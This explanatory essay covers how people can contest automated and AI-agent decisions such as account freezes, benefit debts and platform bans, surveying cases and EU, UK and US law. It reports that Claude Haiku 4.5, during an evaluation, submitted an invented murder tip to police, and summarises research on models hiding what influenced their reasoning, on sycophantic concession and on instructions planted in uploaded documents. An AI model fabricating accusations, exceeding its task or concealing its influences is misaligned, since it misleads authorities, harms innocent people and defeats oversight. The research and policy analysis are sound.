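In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that, of 8,185 people with false alerts in their files, only the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses could sue over the alerts. No business had asked for reports on the other 6,332 during the period at issue. The majority compared their false alerts to a defamatory letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer.

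The comparison to a letter in a drawer is weak, since a credit file is sent out automatically when the person it describes applies for a loan. Any of these 6,332 people could have been treated as Ramirez was the next time they applied for credit. Under the ruling, someone in the shopkeeper's position in the United States may have no federal claim for damages over a false mark until another company has seen it. By then she may already have lost an account or a sale.

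### How one list becomes many

The US Treasury published a list of other people's names, and TransUnion built a product from it. The product wrongly matched Ramirez to the list, and a car dealer treated the match as a fact about him, although the Treasury had not accused him of anything. The salesman could not correct the match, and the Treasury could not fix it by changing its list because the list was not wrong.

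Banks also buy databases that go beyond official lists. World-Check, which Thomson Reuters then owned, combined sanctions lists with news reports and other public material. It listed Finsbury Park Mosque in London under terrorism because of the mosque's links to extremists years earlier, under previous management. HSBC closed the mosque's account in 2014 and said only that serving it fell outside the bank's "risk appetite". The mosque learned the probable reason when journalists saw its World-Check entry. Thomson Reuters apologised in 2017 and paid damages.

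Online platforms also use sanctions lists. Several large companies set up the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism in 2017 to share digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos, so that one company could recognise a file another had found. The forum at first limited the shared database mainly to material linked to groups on the UN's sanctions lists. Each company decides for itself what to do with a match, but if the first company mistakes a news clip for propaganda, the others may repeat the error.

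Information tends to disappear each time one organization passes a listing to the next. A government's file may record dates and doubts, but the UN publishes only a paragraph, a data firm keeps only a category, and a bank sees only a red flag. Additions also spread faster than removals, because a bank that adds a name late may break the law, while one that deletes a name late risks little more than a complaint.

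Legal scholars had noticed these effects before AI agents existed. Gavin Sullivan, who has represented people on the Security Council's 1267 list, argued in *The Law of the List* (2020) that the day-to-day work of compiling and applying the list has changed what officials accept as evidence and as a fair review. Fleur Johns, in *Global governance through the pairing of list and algorithm* (2016), argued that lists and algorithms are increasingly used together to govern and that scholars should study them as a pair.

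The shopkeeper's case shows why the pairing matters for appeals. The sanctions list could be accurate and the software could work as designed, but her account would still be frozen because of how the firm combined them. If she complains to the government, it can truthfully reply that she is not on its list. The law that grew out of the Kadi case gives rights to people whom an authority has listed, but it offers much less to someone whom a private firm has merely matched to a listed person.

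### Disputed bans and a false police tip

In May 2025, users of Pinterest, an image-sharing site, complained that it had banned them in large numbers without explanation. The company admitted that an internal error had led it to deactivate accounts, and restored many of them. That summer, users of Instagram and Facebook made similar complaints against Meta, which owns both. Some said Meta had accused them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. More than 27,000 people signed a petition that blamed Meta's AI moderation.

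Meta acknowledged a technical error that affected some Facebook groups but denied a wider problem. The BBC described three men whose accounts Meta restored after journalists contacted its press office. These cases show that Meta made some serious mistakes and that its ordinary appeals process failed to catch them. Outsiders cannot determine how many of the petitioners were innocent or whether AI was to blame, because only Meta can compare the cases and look for a common cause.

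An AI agent can invent the accusation itself. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was doing an automated exercise in which it made up and carried out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model filled in the form, writing that it might have information and recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page contained no description of a suspect, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

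Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid forms. A person would probably have understood that a made-up murder tip was unacceptable, even though the list did not prohibit it.

The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases, some on government websites, and rates the real-world impact of those found so far as minimal.

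That seems a fair description of the Philadelphia case, since the tip named no one and no detective acted on it. But only the spam label kept the tip from investigators, and whoever or whatever applied the label did not know the tip was false. If the page had named a suspect, the model might have placed a real person near the scene of a murder. That person could not have learned that the witness did not exist, and for 81 days neither could the police.

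### One-off errors and shared defects

If a clerk mistypes one claimant's wages, correcting her file fixes the error. Income spreading, by contrast, could misjudge anyone who had worked for only part of a quarter, and correcting one file would leave the formula in place for the next person. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* similarly distinguishes complaints that a decision got one person's facts wrong from complaints that the tool itself is badly designed.

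A low overall error rate can hide a defect that affects everyone in a particular group. An agent that decides a million cases and gets 99% of them right still makes 10,000 mistakes, and these could be the cases of all 10,000 people who have two jobs. An auditor who checked 100 random cases would find about one mistake, and might well attribute it to chance. The defect would become obvious only when someone compared the mistakes with each other or checked people with two jobs separately.

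A single case doesn't always show which kind of error has occurred. In the Philadelphia case, the gap in the model's instructions applied to every run of the exercise, and any page with a form could have exposed it. Yet the tip itself looks like a one-off, since the model is unlikely to write those sentences about that murder again. Anthropic treats the submission of sensitive forms as one of four categories of behaviour it found, which suggests it sees more than an isolated slip.

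AI agents may make shared defects both more common and harder to notice. If a bank, a marketplace and a payment firm all use the same underlying model, they may all misread the shopkeeper's records in the same way. Each could then take the others' decisions as confirmation, even though all three resulted from the same error. Older software like MiDAS gave the same answer every time it received the same data, but an agent may treat two identical cases differently. A defect might therefore affect only some of the people exposed to it, and the company could point to the rest as evidence that nothing was wrong.

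The Psyche essay concludes that regular audits or an ombudsman would deal with bad tools better than individual appeals, partly because people with money and education are more likely to appeal. Evidence from Michigan supports that argument, since nobody had appealed any of the 62,784 findings in its review and most of them were wrong. In Australia, individual appeals did expose the defect, which Carney identified in March 2017. But the government kept using averages for more than two and a half years because nothing obliged it to apply his reasoning to anyone else.

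## What must people be told to be able to contest an automated decision?

Carney could identify the flaw in Robodebt because he could examine how Centrelink had calculated a debt and knew what the law required. Most people who receive a debt notice, a ban or a freeze have neither that access nor that knowledge. A firm or agency can tell them four things: that it made a decision and what kind of system took part; what rule it applied; what facts it relied on; and how the system got from those facts to the result. Companies and lawmakers tend to call all four "transparency" or "explanation", but a person who is told only one of them may still lack the information she needs to contest the decision.

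### What the shopkeeper could prove

The payment firm could have sent the shopkeeper any of these messages.

| Information | What the firm might write | What she could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | "Our automated system froze your account on Friday night" | Complain and ask for a person to look, without knowing what to say |
| Rule | "We freeze accounts that pay a sanctioned person or a business he controls" | Argue that the rule does not cover her payments |
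| Facts | "You paid a wholesaler whose contact has the same name and birth year as a sanctioned man" | Send a copy of the contact's passport |
| Method | "The software compared names and birth years but not nationalities" | Show how the mistake happened, and that other customers may have the same problem |

She can prove that the firm has the wrong man only if she is told the facts, and one call to the wholesaler might then be enough. If she is also told the rule, she can argue that her payments might have been lawful even if he were the sanctioned man. Sanctions usually extend to companies that a listed person owns or controls, and a contact person may not own or control the company.

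The method is much less useful to her. If the firm told her only that a name scored 91 against a threshold of 85, she still wouldn't know whose name it was. The score would be more helpful to a reviewer looking for other customers whose accounts were wrongly frozen.

The facts she needs also concern someone else. If the firm tells her that her contact at the wholesaler resembles a terrorist financier, an innocent man may lose a customer. The firm could instead ask for proof of the contact's identity without saying whom he resembles. That would give her enough to clear up the mistake, although she could probably guess why the firm was asking.

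### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. When such a decision is allowed, the person can usually ask for human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. She can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this entitled her to an explanation of her own case.

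*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, settled that a person subject to an automated decision has a right to an explanation of it. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her a bad risk. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet sent her showed that she had very good credit. It told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that anything further was a trade secret.

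An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already told her enough. She sued again. An expert appointed by the second court thought she should receive her data, the formula, the value the company had assigned her for each factor, and a list of other scores covering a year, so that she could check whether the company was telling the truth.

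The Court of Justice instead required the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used and to contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because an ordinary person could not follow them. But the complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had shown CK, the company had to explain the difference.

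The court also distinguished the explanation from the right to see one's personal data and check that they are correct. This older right may be more useful to someone facing an enforcement decision. Learning how MiDAS scored discrepancies would have helped Cahoo little, but she could have seen what had gone wrong from a copy of the record showing an unanswered questionnaire.

If EU law applied to the shopkeeper, she would seem to have a good claim to an explanation, because nobody at the firm looked at her case. A firm could try to avoid the duty to explain by having an employee approve each freeze. The court made this harder in 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. National law can restrict these rights, for example to protect other people, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

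### Reasons under the Digital Services Act

Under the GDPR, a user has to ask for an explanation. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act instead requires the company to send a statement of reasons no later than the moment a restriction takes effect. The article covers hosting services, meaning companies that store what users post. It applies when they remove or demote a post, stop payments or suspend an account because of illegal content or a breach of their terms.

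The statement must set out the restriction and how long it lasts, the facts and circumstances relied on, the legal or contractual ground and why the content breaches it, and the ways to appeal. Where relevant, it must also say whether the company used automation to detect the content or make the decision. These duties cover the first three kinds of information well but require little of the fourth, which is probably right for most bans. A father banned for child exploitation, for example, needs to know which photograph led to the ban but not how the image classifier works.

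The reasons must be as precise as reasonably possible and must let the user use the appeal routes effectively. On that wording, a message that names only a category, such as "child safety", should not be enough.

The article does not require platforms to give reasons for decisions about deceptive commercial content sent in high volumes. This sensibly spares them from writing to spammers, but a small business mistaken for a spammer may get no reasons either. The shopkeeper has fewer rights against a payment firm, which is not ordinarily a hosting service, than she would have if an online marketplace had suspended her shop.

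### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people seriously affected by a decision the right to ask the organisation using the AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even when a person makes the final decision, but only if the Act lists the system's use as high-risk and other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

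*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes that lawmakers added the article late in the drafting. Drawing on experience with a credit-scoring system, it finds that software that generates explanations is inadequate for the purpose, and it calls for a broad reading of "explanation". That reading fits the article's wording, since the main elements of a decision surely include the facts behind it as well as how the model works.

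The right formally applies from 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). In July 2026 the EU postponed the main requirements for listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (FPF, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026), but the amended text of Article 113 does not include Article 86 among the exceptions to the general start date (Holistic AI, *Article 113*).

The right may do little before the end of 2027. The EU has postponed the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so a company could argue that no system qualifies yet. The amending regulation also exempts systems already in use before the postponed rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities must still make their existing systems comply by August 2030. A court might read Article 86 more generously, because the article refers directly to the list of high-risk uses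 and does not mention the postponed rules.

The list covers systems that decide whether to grant, reduce or reclaim public benefits, so it would cover a European version of MiDAS. It also covers credit scoring, but not software for detecting financial fraud. A private firm's sanctions screening isn't on the list, so Article 86 probably doesn't give the shopkeeper a right to an explanation.

### Would a different fact have changed the result?

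The Court of Justice suggested that, in a case like CK's, it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. A bank might write, "We would have approved your loan if your income had been €5,000 higher." Software can find such explanations by adjusting the inputs slightly until the result changes, so nobody needs to understand how the model works internally.

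Counterfactual explanations suit someone who accepts the decision and wants to do better next time, which researchers call recourse. But someone who contests a decision thinks it was wrong, and the company may prefer that she not find out why. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) examines how well counterfactuals serve her in three situations.

Counterfactual explanations help most with discrimination. "You would have got an interview if you had been white" is strong grounds for a complaint. But many counterfactuals are true of the same decision, and the employer can choose to send one about work experience instead. Checking for discrimination also takes many tests, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of characteristics. A model might reject a candidate who would have succeeded as a white man but not as a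 white woman or as a man of her own race, so testing race and sex separately would miss the problem.

Counterfactual explanations help less when a generally sound model is wrong about an unusual person. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a model predicts that a vegan is at high risk of chronic fatigue, presumably because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan" helps him find the error only if he knows enough medicine to recognize it.

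Huang and Grote consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to find errors in the data. If a bank has recorded a woman's debts wrongly and tells her that she needed a debt-to-income ratio below a certain figure, she might spot the error by calculating that hers was already lower. But the bank might not give her that counterfactual, and showing her the record is simpler.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion more formally. In a simplified version applied to freezes, a firm holds data *x* about a customer, its model estimates the probability *p(x)* that she has broken a rule, and the firm freezes her account if *p(x)* exceeds a threshold *t*. Suppose the firm tells her that 40 payments to the wholesaler would have been fine but 41 were too many. She may well feel that one payment can't matter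 that much. If she is right, the firm has made a mistake somewhere near her case, but the mistake might be that it was too lenient with the customer who made 40.

They propose three kinds of evidence that should lead a firm to reverse a decision by its own standards:

- Some of the data in *x* are wrong, and correcting them would change the result.
- A fact missing from *x* would overrule the decision. The wholesaler's passport is evidence of this kind.
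- Other models with equally good support disagree about her, so the result depended on an arbitrary choice of model.

The third kind could be useful for contesting decisions by AI agents. If an agent reviewed the shopkeeper's file ten times and froze her account only four times, the freeze was partly due to chance. Only the firm can easily run that test, so a reviewer would need the power to order it.

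A counterfactual can also mislead someone who takes it at face value. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that a counterfactual gives no reliable information about how a model behaves unless it holds over some range of cases. For example, an applicant might get a loan if she raises her savings by the suggested amount, but be refused if she also opens a checking account. The paper proposes attaching a card that states the range.

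The argument against relying on counterfactuals is strong for enforcement, where many of the known failures were errors of data or matching. But Huang and Grote go too far in saying that asking people to confirm their records guarantees that any error will be found. In Robodebt, the annual income on file was often correct, and the error was dividing it by 26 to estimate fortnightly income. Someone checking the record would have confirmed the annual figure and still received a false debt. People needed one sentence telling them that the calculation assumed they earned the same amount every fortnight.

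Huang and Grote suggest giving people better counterfactuals by letting them ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows what to ask. The case worker seems more valuable than the questions. Robodebt claimants needed someone who knew that the law required the use of fortnightly earnings more than they needed a chance to ask the software more questions.

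### What an agent has to record

A reviewer can tell someone the facts and the method behind a decision only if the agent recorded them. An engineer could reconstruct a MiDAS decision by running the same data through the program again. Rerunning an agent may not reproduce its decision, because it might have read a web page that changed the next day, so the agent has to record what it saw at the time.

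Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe each action by who passed authority to whom, what the agent asked a tool to do and to what, the limits of its permission, the circumstances, and where the information that prompted it came from. Their review of 89 sources found few documented deployments in which an action can reliably be traced to a responsible person, kept within what that person delegated, and contested afterwards. For the shopkeeper's freeze, a usable record would include:

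- the firm's instruction to the agent, the version of its freezing rule and the version of the model;
- the three payments, the sanctions entry as it stood that night, the fields compared and the score;
- anything else the agent read, including documents it fetched and messages from other agents;
- the exact command that froze the account, when it ran, and whether anyone approved it;
- the mark on her customer record and every company that received it.

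The source of the information matters because somebody may have planted it. If a rival put an instruction in an invoice telling the agent to treat the shop as suspicious, a log that recorded only the freeze would not show why it happened.

Many agent builders already keep detailed logs, but mainly to find bugs. *When Agents Act Unwatched* surveyed 63 public papers, manuals and policy documents. Of these, 37 clearly described logs or similar traces, but only one clearly provided a way to contest an action. Another 28 mentioned a way to challenge an action but didn't give enough detail to show how it would work.

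The survey can't show how common appeals are in working systems. The authors chose documents for their technical detail, one researcher classified them, and companies may handle complaints in ways they don't publish. The survey does suggest that designers describe what agents do much more carefully than what happens when someone objects.

The survey recommends giving each action an identifier so that a complaint leads to the right record, giving affected people a limited view of that record, and keeping the evidence long enough for them to discover the harm. It is hard to say how long that is. The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip after 81 days, and Cahoo learned of her debt about two years after she stopped receiving benefits. But storing everything an agent reads about every customer would create a large archive of private information, mostly about people who never appeal.

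### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

AI agents can write a reason for everything they do, and many write out their reasoning before they act. A statement of reasons copied from this text may be incomplete, because a model can be influenced by something the text leaves out.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so the models were not omitting it to save space.

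The questions were artificial and the models are now old, so we can't infer much from the percentages about a current agent that freezes accounts. But the same problem would be serious in such an agent, which might react to the shopkeeper's surname and mention only her invoices in its explanation. Models can also invent facts, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in its tip to the Philadelphia police.

Software that explains a model from outside can also mislead. SHAP, a popular method, divides a prediction into a contribution from each input. *We Need Explanation Cards* describes a doctor who uses it to understand a patient's predicted risk of heart disease. The SHAP values for similar patients seem to show that the predicted risk rises with age, but increasing only this patient's age lowered the model's prediction. Each contribution can depend on all the other inputs, so a chart of one input's contributions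 can mislead readers about whether increasing that input raises or lowers the prediction.

A second AI may also miss the problem, particularly if it is the same model reading the first one's summary. Only four of the 63 documents in *When Agents Act Unwatched* clearly described a check independent of the agent that had acted.

In an individual appeal, a reviewer can largely get around this problem by requiring the firm to prove the facts it states and show that they justify the freeze under its rule. The EU had to defend its stated reasons for listing Kadi in much the same way. A false or insufficient reason then fails, regardless of how the model reached its decision. But if the agent singled out the person appealing because of her surname and then found a real breach, this test would miss the discrimination. To detect it, the reviewer would have to change the surname in a copy of the file,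 run the agent many times on both versions and compare the results.

That test is also relevant to the GDPR, which after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires an account of the procedure "actually applied". A company that only forwards its model's own explanation has not shown that it meets this standard.

### When a firm has good reason to keep quiet

Preventing competitors from copying a firm's model is the weakest reason for secrecy in an individual appeal, since the person appealing rarely needs the formula. The Court of Justice ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. It also ruled that Austria could not keep a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

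The risk of evasion is more serious. If a payment firm publishes its name-matching threshold, a sanctioned man can test spellings until one gets through. Letting customers question the model makes this easier, and Huang and Grote warn that people who already have advantages are best placed to exploit what they learn. These are good reasons to hide thresholds, weights and the full list of warning signs, but much weaker reasons to hide the three invoices. The shopkeeper already knows she paid them, and anyone can guess that a payment firm checks names against sanctions lists.

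Some facts have to stay secret for a time. In Britain, a bank that has reported a customer to the police can commit a crime by telling her, if doing so is likely to harm an investigation. A government may also have supplied information on condition that nobody pass it on. Even then, the firm should have to show that the reason for secrecy applies to each item it withholds, and to review that decision once the investigation ends.

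Kadi II allows a summary of the evidence, which is a partial solution. The summary works if it contains the fact the person can dispute. "Payments to a supplier in March raised a sanctions concern" would let the shopkeeper gather invoices and identity documents, while "links to a sanctioned person" would not tell her what to disprove. In 2009, Britain's highest court held in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* that a terrorism suspect under strict restrictions must be told enough about the allegations to give his special advocate effective instructions, even if the supporting evidence stays secret. That is a sensible minimum for a long freeze too.

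Another option is to let someone cleared for the purpose see everything, as the UN Ombudsperson does when a government agrees to share classified files. EU trade-secret law is less restrictive. In lawsuits over stolen secrets, a court can limit access to a small group, but the group must include at least one person from each side and each side's lawyers. For commercial secrets, the EU approach seems better than excluding the affected person.

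A cleared reviewer can check whether the firm followed its rule and whether the evidence exists, but lacks the affected person's knowledge. The shopkeeper might recognise the name in the file as belonging to the man who has delivered her cumin for ten years, and know whom to call for his passport. A reviewer who can't mention the name to her may see nothing wrong with the match.

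## Who should decide an appeal: a person, another AI or an outside body?

The payment firm could have an employee or a second AI agent read the shopkeeper's evidence and decide whether to release her money, or a body the firm does not control could decide. Lawmakers have mostly asked for a person but have said little about what that person must do.

### Rights to a human reviewer in late 2026

The GDPR comes closest to a general right to a human decision. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. The article itself guarantees human intervention only when the company relies on the contract or consent exception.

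In December 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision, so companies cannot always escape the article by splitting the work between them. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which had scored a woman whom a lender then refused a loan. When she asked how it had reached the score, SCHUFA told her little and argued that the lender had made the decision. If the court had agreed, nobody would have owed her an explanation, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. The court's reasoning might also cover the mark on the shopkeeper's record, if her bank buys the firm's risk data and closes her account because of it.

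The European Commission has since proposed to loosen Article 22, which the court had read as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that a draft compromise between governments dropped the change. The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The ban remains in force until they finish negotiating with the European Parliament, which is the next step according to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

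Article 20 of the Digital Services Act lets software do most of the work of reviewing complaints, but "appropriately qualified staff" must supervise the decisions, and platforms cannot leave them to software alone. Online platforms, except small ones, must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a restriction, and must reverse it promptly if the complaint shows that it was wrong. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reported that users had contested 165 million decisions inside platforms by early 2026, and that the platforms reversed about 30% of them. Over two years that would be about 226,000 complaints a day, so people probably did not read each one closely.

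Couriers and drivers have a stronger right under the EU's Platform Work Directive, which member countries had to write into national law by 2 December 2026. When a company assigns work through an app, a person must make any initial decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The worker must get written reasons, can ask for a review and must receive an answer within two weeks. Staff who oversee the software must have the authority to override it, and the directive protects them from dismissal for doing so, which few other laws do.

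In Britain, by contrast, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 keeps a general restriction only for significant automated decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or religion. For other significant decisions, a firm can let software decide as long as it tells the person affected and lets them respond, contest the result and get a human to intervene. If the shopkeeper lives in Britain, the agent may freeze her account by itself, but she can then ask for a human to intervene.

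In the United States, a 2025 memo from the White House budget office, M-25-21, requires federal agencies to offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate", if AI output is the main basis for a decision with serious effects. Agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI and classed 445 of them as high-impact, according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. Claimants generally cannot enforce the memo in court because it is an instruction to agencies, and it would not have applied to MiDAS, a state system.

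A firm could comply with most of these laws by employing someone who spends a minute on each file and usually agrees with the software.

### A right to contest, or a right to a good machine?

The American law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue for a right to contest significant decisions made by AI, including decisions by private companies. They regard the ability to challenge such decisions as a core principle of the rule of law. American proposals had largely ignored this right in favour of system-wide tools such as audits and impact assessments.

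Possible models include schemes that already handle private disputes quickly and in large numbers. Under the US Fair Credit Billing Act, a cardholder who disputes a charge in writing within 60 days doesn't have to pay the disputed amount while the card company investigates. Under American copyright law, a platform that has removed a video after a copyright complaint must generally restore it about two weeks after the user objects, unless the complainant sues. Nobody at the platform has to decide who is right. A scheme can therefore give people a right to contest a decision without giving them a right to have a human decide the appeal.

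In the Psyche essay, Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues against having a person decide. He writes that adding human review even to a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes, a finding he traces to work by the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954. He also doubts that appeals correct the right mistakes. In 2020 the International Baccalaureate cancelled its final exams because of the pandemic and estimated grades for 175,000 students, partly from past data. If appeals had been available and wealthy parents had used them most, they might have won undeserved increases for their children, and the overall error rate could have risen. Huq prefers audits or an ombudsman to enforce a right to a "well-calibrated instrument", with designers required to justify their choices against the best technology available.

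Huq is right that a better machine helps people who would never appeal. But a tool that is well calibrated in the statistical sense can still be wrong about many people. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 customers a 70% chance of having broken a rule, and 700 of them have. The tool is perfectly calibrated, but if the firm freezes all 1,000 accounts, it freezes those of 300 innocent people. Further study of the tool's overall performance will not identify them, so they have to be able to bring evidence that the tool did not have.

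Meehl's work supports this more than it might seem to. He compared experts with formulas that used much the same information, and later research has mostly favoured the formulas. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such comparisons and found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average. But Meehl described an exception. A formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every Friday, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. A reviewer who only rereads the file will probably do worse than a good formula, but the wholesaler's passport, like the broken leg, gives a reviewer who sees it information that the formula lacked.

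Huq's other evidence comes from Michigan, where the state reversed 44% of the fraud findings that investigators had helped to make. He calls the investigators' record not much better than flipping a coin, which is unfair to them. If a tenth of the claimants had committed fraud and the agency had flipped a coin for each one, 90% of its fraud findings would have been false.

Even with a person involved, roughly 10,000 findings were wrong. The investigators worked under the same rules as MiDAS and often from the same faulty data. Their error rate was about half the 85% for MiDAS alone, but that gap may reflect easier cases as well as better judgement. Michigan is good evidence that adding an employee to a bad system does not fix it. It is much weaker evidence about appeals, since none of these claimants had appealed and many had never given their side.

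### When reviewers follow the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over other evidence. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured it in 2023 by giving 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system as they classified mammograms. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Expertise reduced the effect, but even very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 45%.

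Human reviewers don't always defer to an algorithm. In experiments in the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that people were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, participants followed a negative score more readily when it fitted a stereotype about the person's ethnic group, though this pattern did not recur in a later experiment with civil servants. If the tendency is real, a reviewer might correct the machine's errors for appellants she finds sympathetic and let them stand for others, which would be worse than always deferring to it.

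Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the people were better than the AI to begin with. For appeals, this suggests using human reviewers where they have an advantage, such as in judging a witness or phoning a supplier, rather than to double-check a score.

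A firm could also show a reviewer the evidence and the appellant's reply, have her write down a provisional answer, and only then reveal what the agent decided. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that measures like this reduced people's reliance on wrong AI suggestions, although participants liked the measures less. They also take time, so a firm that pays reviewers by the case has a reason to drop them.

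A firm can also test its reviewers by slipping invented cases with known errors into their queue. If the reviewers catch only a third of those errors, a low overturn rate on real appeals is no evidence that the original decisions were sound.

### Giving the appeal to another AI

The shopkeeper appeals on a Saturday, and her rent is due on Monday. An AI reviewer could read her documents that night, when the firm may have no qualified person at work. It also would not tire towards the end of a shift or resent a customer for contradicting it.

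Some tests suggest that AI models apply rules more strictly than judges do. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to US federal judges. Different versions of the case varied the precedents and how sympathetic the defendant was. Sympathy influenced the judges much more than precedent did, and the opposite was true of GPT-4o. This strictness is useful for checking whether a firm followed its own rule for freezing accounts, but less so when the rule itself needs an exception. The experiment also supplied the facts, whereas in Robodebt and the case of the mosque's closed account, somebody had got the facts wrong or failed to check them.

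A reviewer with a high accuracy score can still handle appeals badly. Suppose an agent decides 100,000 cases and gets 1,000 wrong, and those 1,000 people all appeal. A second model reviews the appeals, and it would get 5% of the full 100,000 cases wrong. If its errors are unrelated to the first agent's, it will miss about 50 of the 1,000 mistakes. If it tends to get the same cases wrong, such as those with unusual names or half-empty files, it might miss 500. The reviewer is 95% accurate overall in both scenarios, so a firm must test it on cases the first agent got wrong to learn how many mistakes it will correct.

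Different AI models make some of the same errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they had picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges give higher ratings to answers from models similar to themselves. Having another supplier's model review appeals therefore helps, but less than one might expect, because it may still repeat the first model's errors.

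New evidence does more to restore independence, since even the original model may drop the match once it has the passport. People often provide such information if the form has room for it. Meta began letting users explain why a post did not break its rules after the Oversight Board urged it to. In February 2024, Meta received more than 7 million appeals over removals for hateful conduct, and four in five of the users who appealed added an explanation, according to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*.

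An AI reviewer must also be able to reject an appeal. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues asked several models questions and responded to the answers by saying they didn't think they were right. Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. Current models are much better, but an appeal is a similar challenge, so firms should check how the reviewer responds when a person objects without offering any new facts. They should also expect some appellants to hide instructions to the model in the documents they upload.

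These weaknesses differ in how much harm they do. An AI that wrongly refuses an appeal leaves an innocent person's money frozen, possibly with no further appeal, while one that wrongly grants an appeal may release money to a guilty person. A firm could limit both harms by letting the AI release a modest sum by itself but requiring a person to approve every refusal. The shopkeeper would then have her rent on Saturday night. This arrangement would also fit the Digital Services Act's ban on purely automated complaint decisions better than letting the AI refuse appeals by itself and requiring a person to approve each release.

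### AI inside official appeals

Government agencies have so far used AI in appeals mostly as an assistant. The US Social Security Administration has for years used a program called Insight to check draft disability decisions for signs of error, such as contradictions. Private arbitration has gone further. In late 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued only in writing. It drafts the award, and a human arbitrator has to approve it.

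*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes to rebuild court review of American agencies around the AI systems they use. Each agency would keep a dossier on every system, covering its purpose, versions, tests and monitoring. Changing a model enough to alter the rule it applies would require the same legal process as changing the rule. Courts would defer to an agency that had audited its AI against set standards for accuracy, fairness and quality, a principle the article calls "deference to audit". One audit could support many decisions, so the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of cases.

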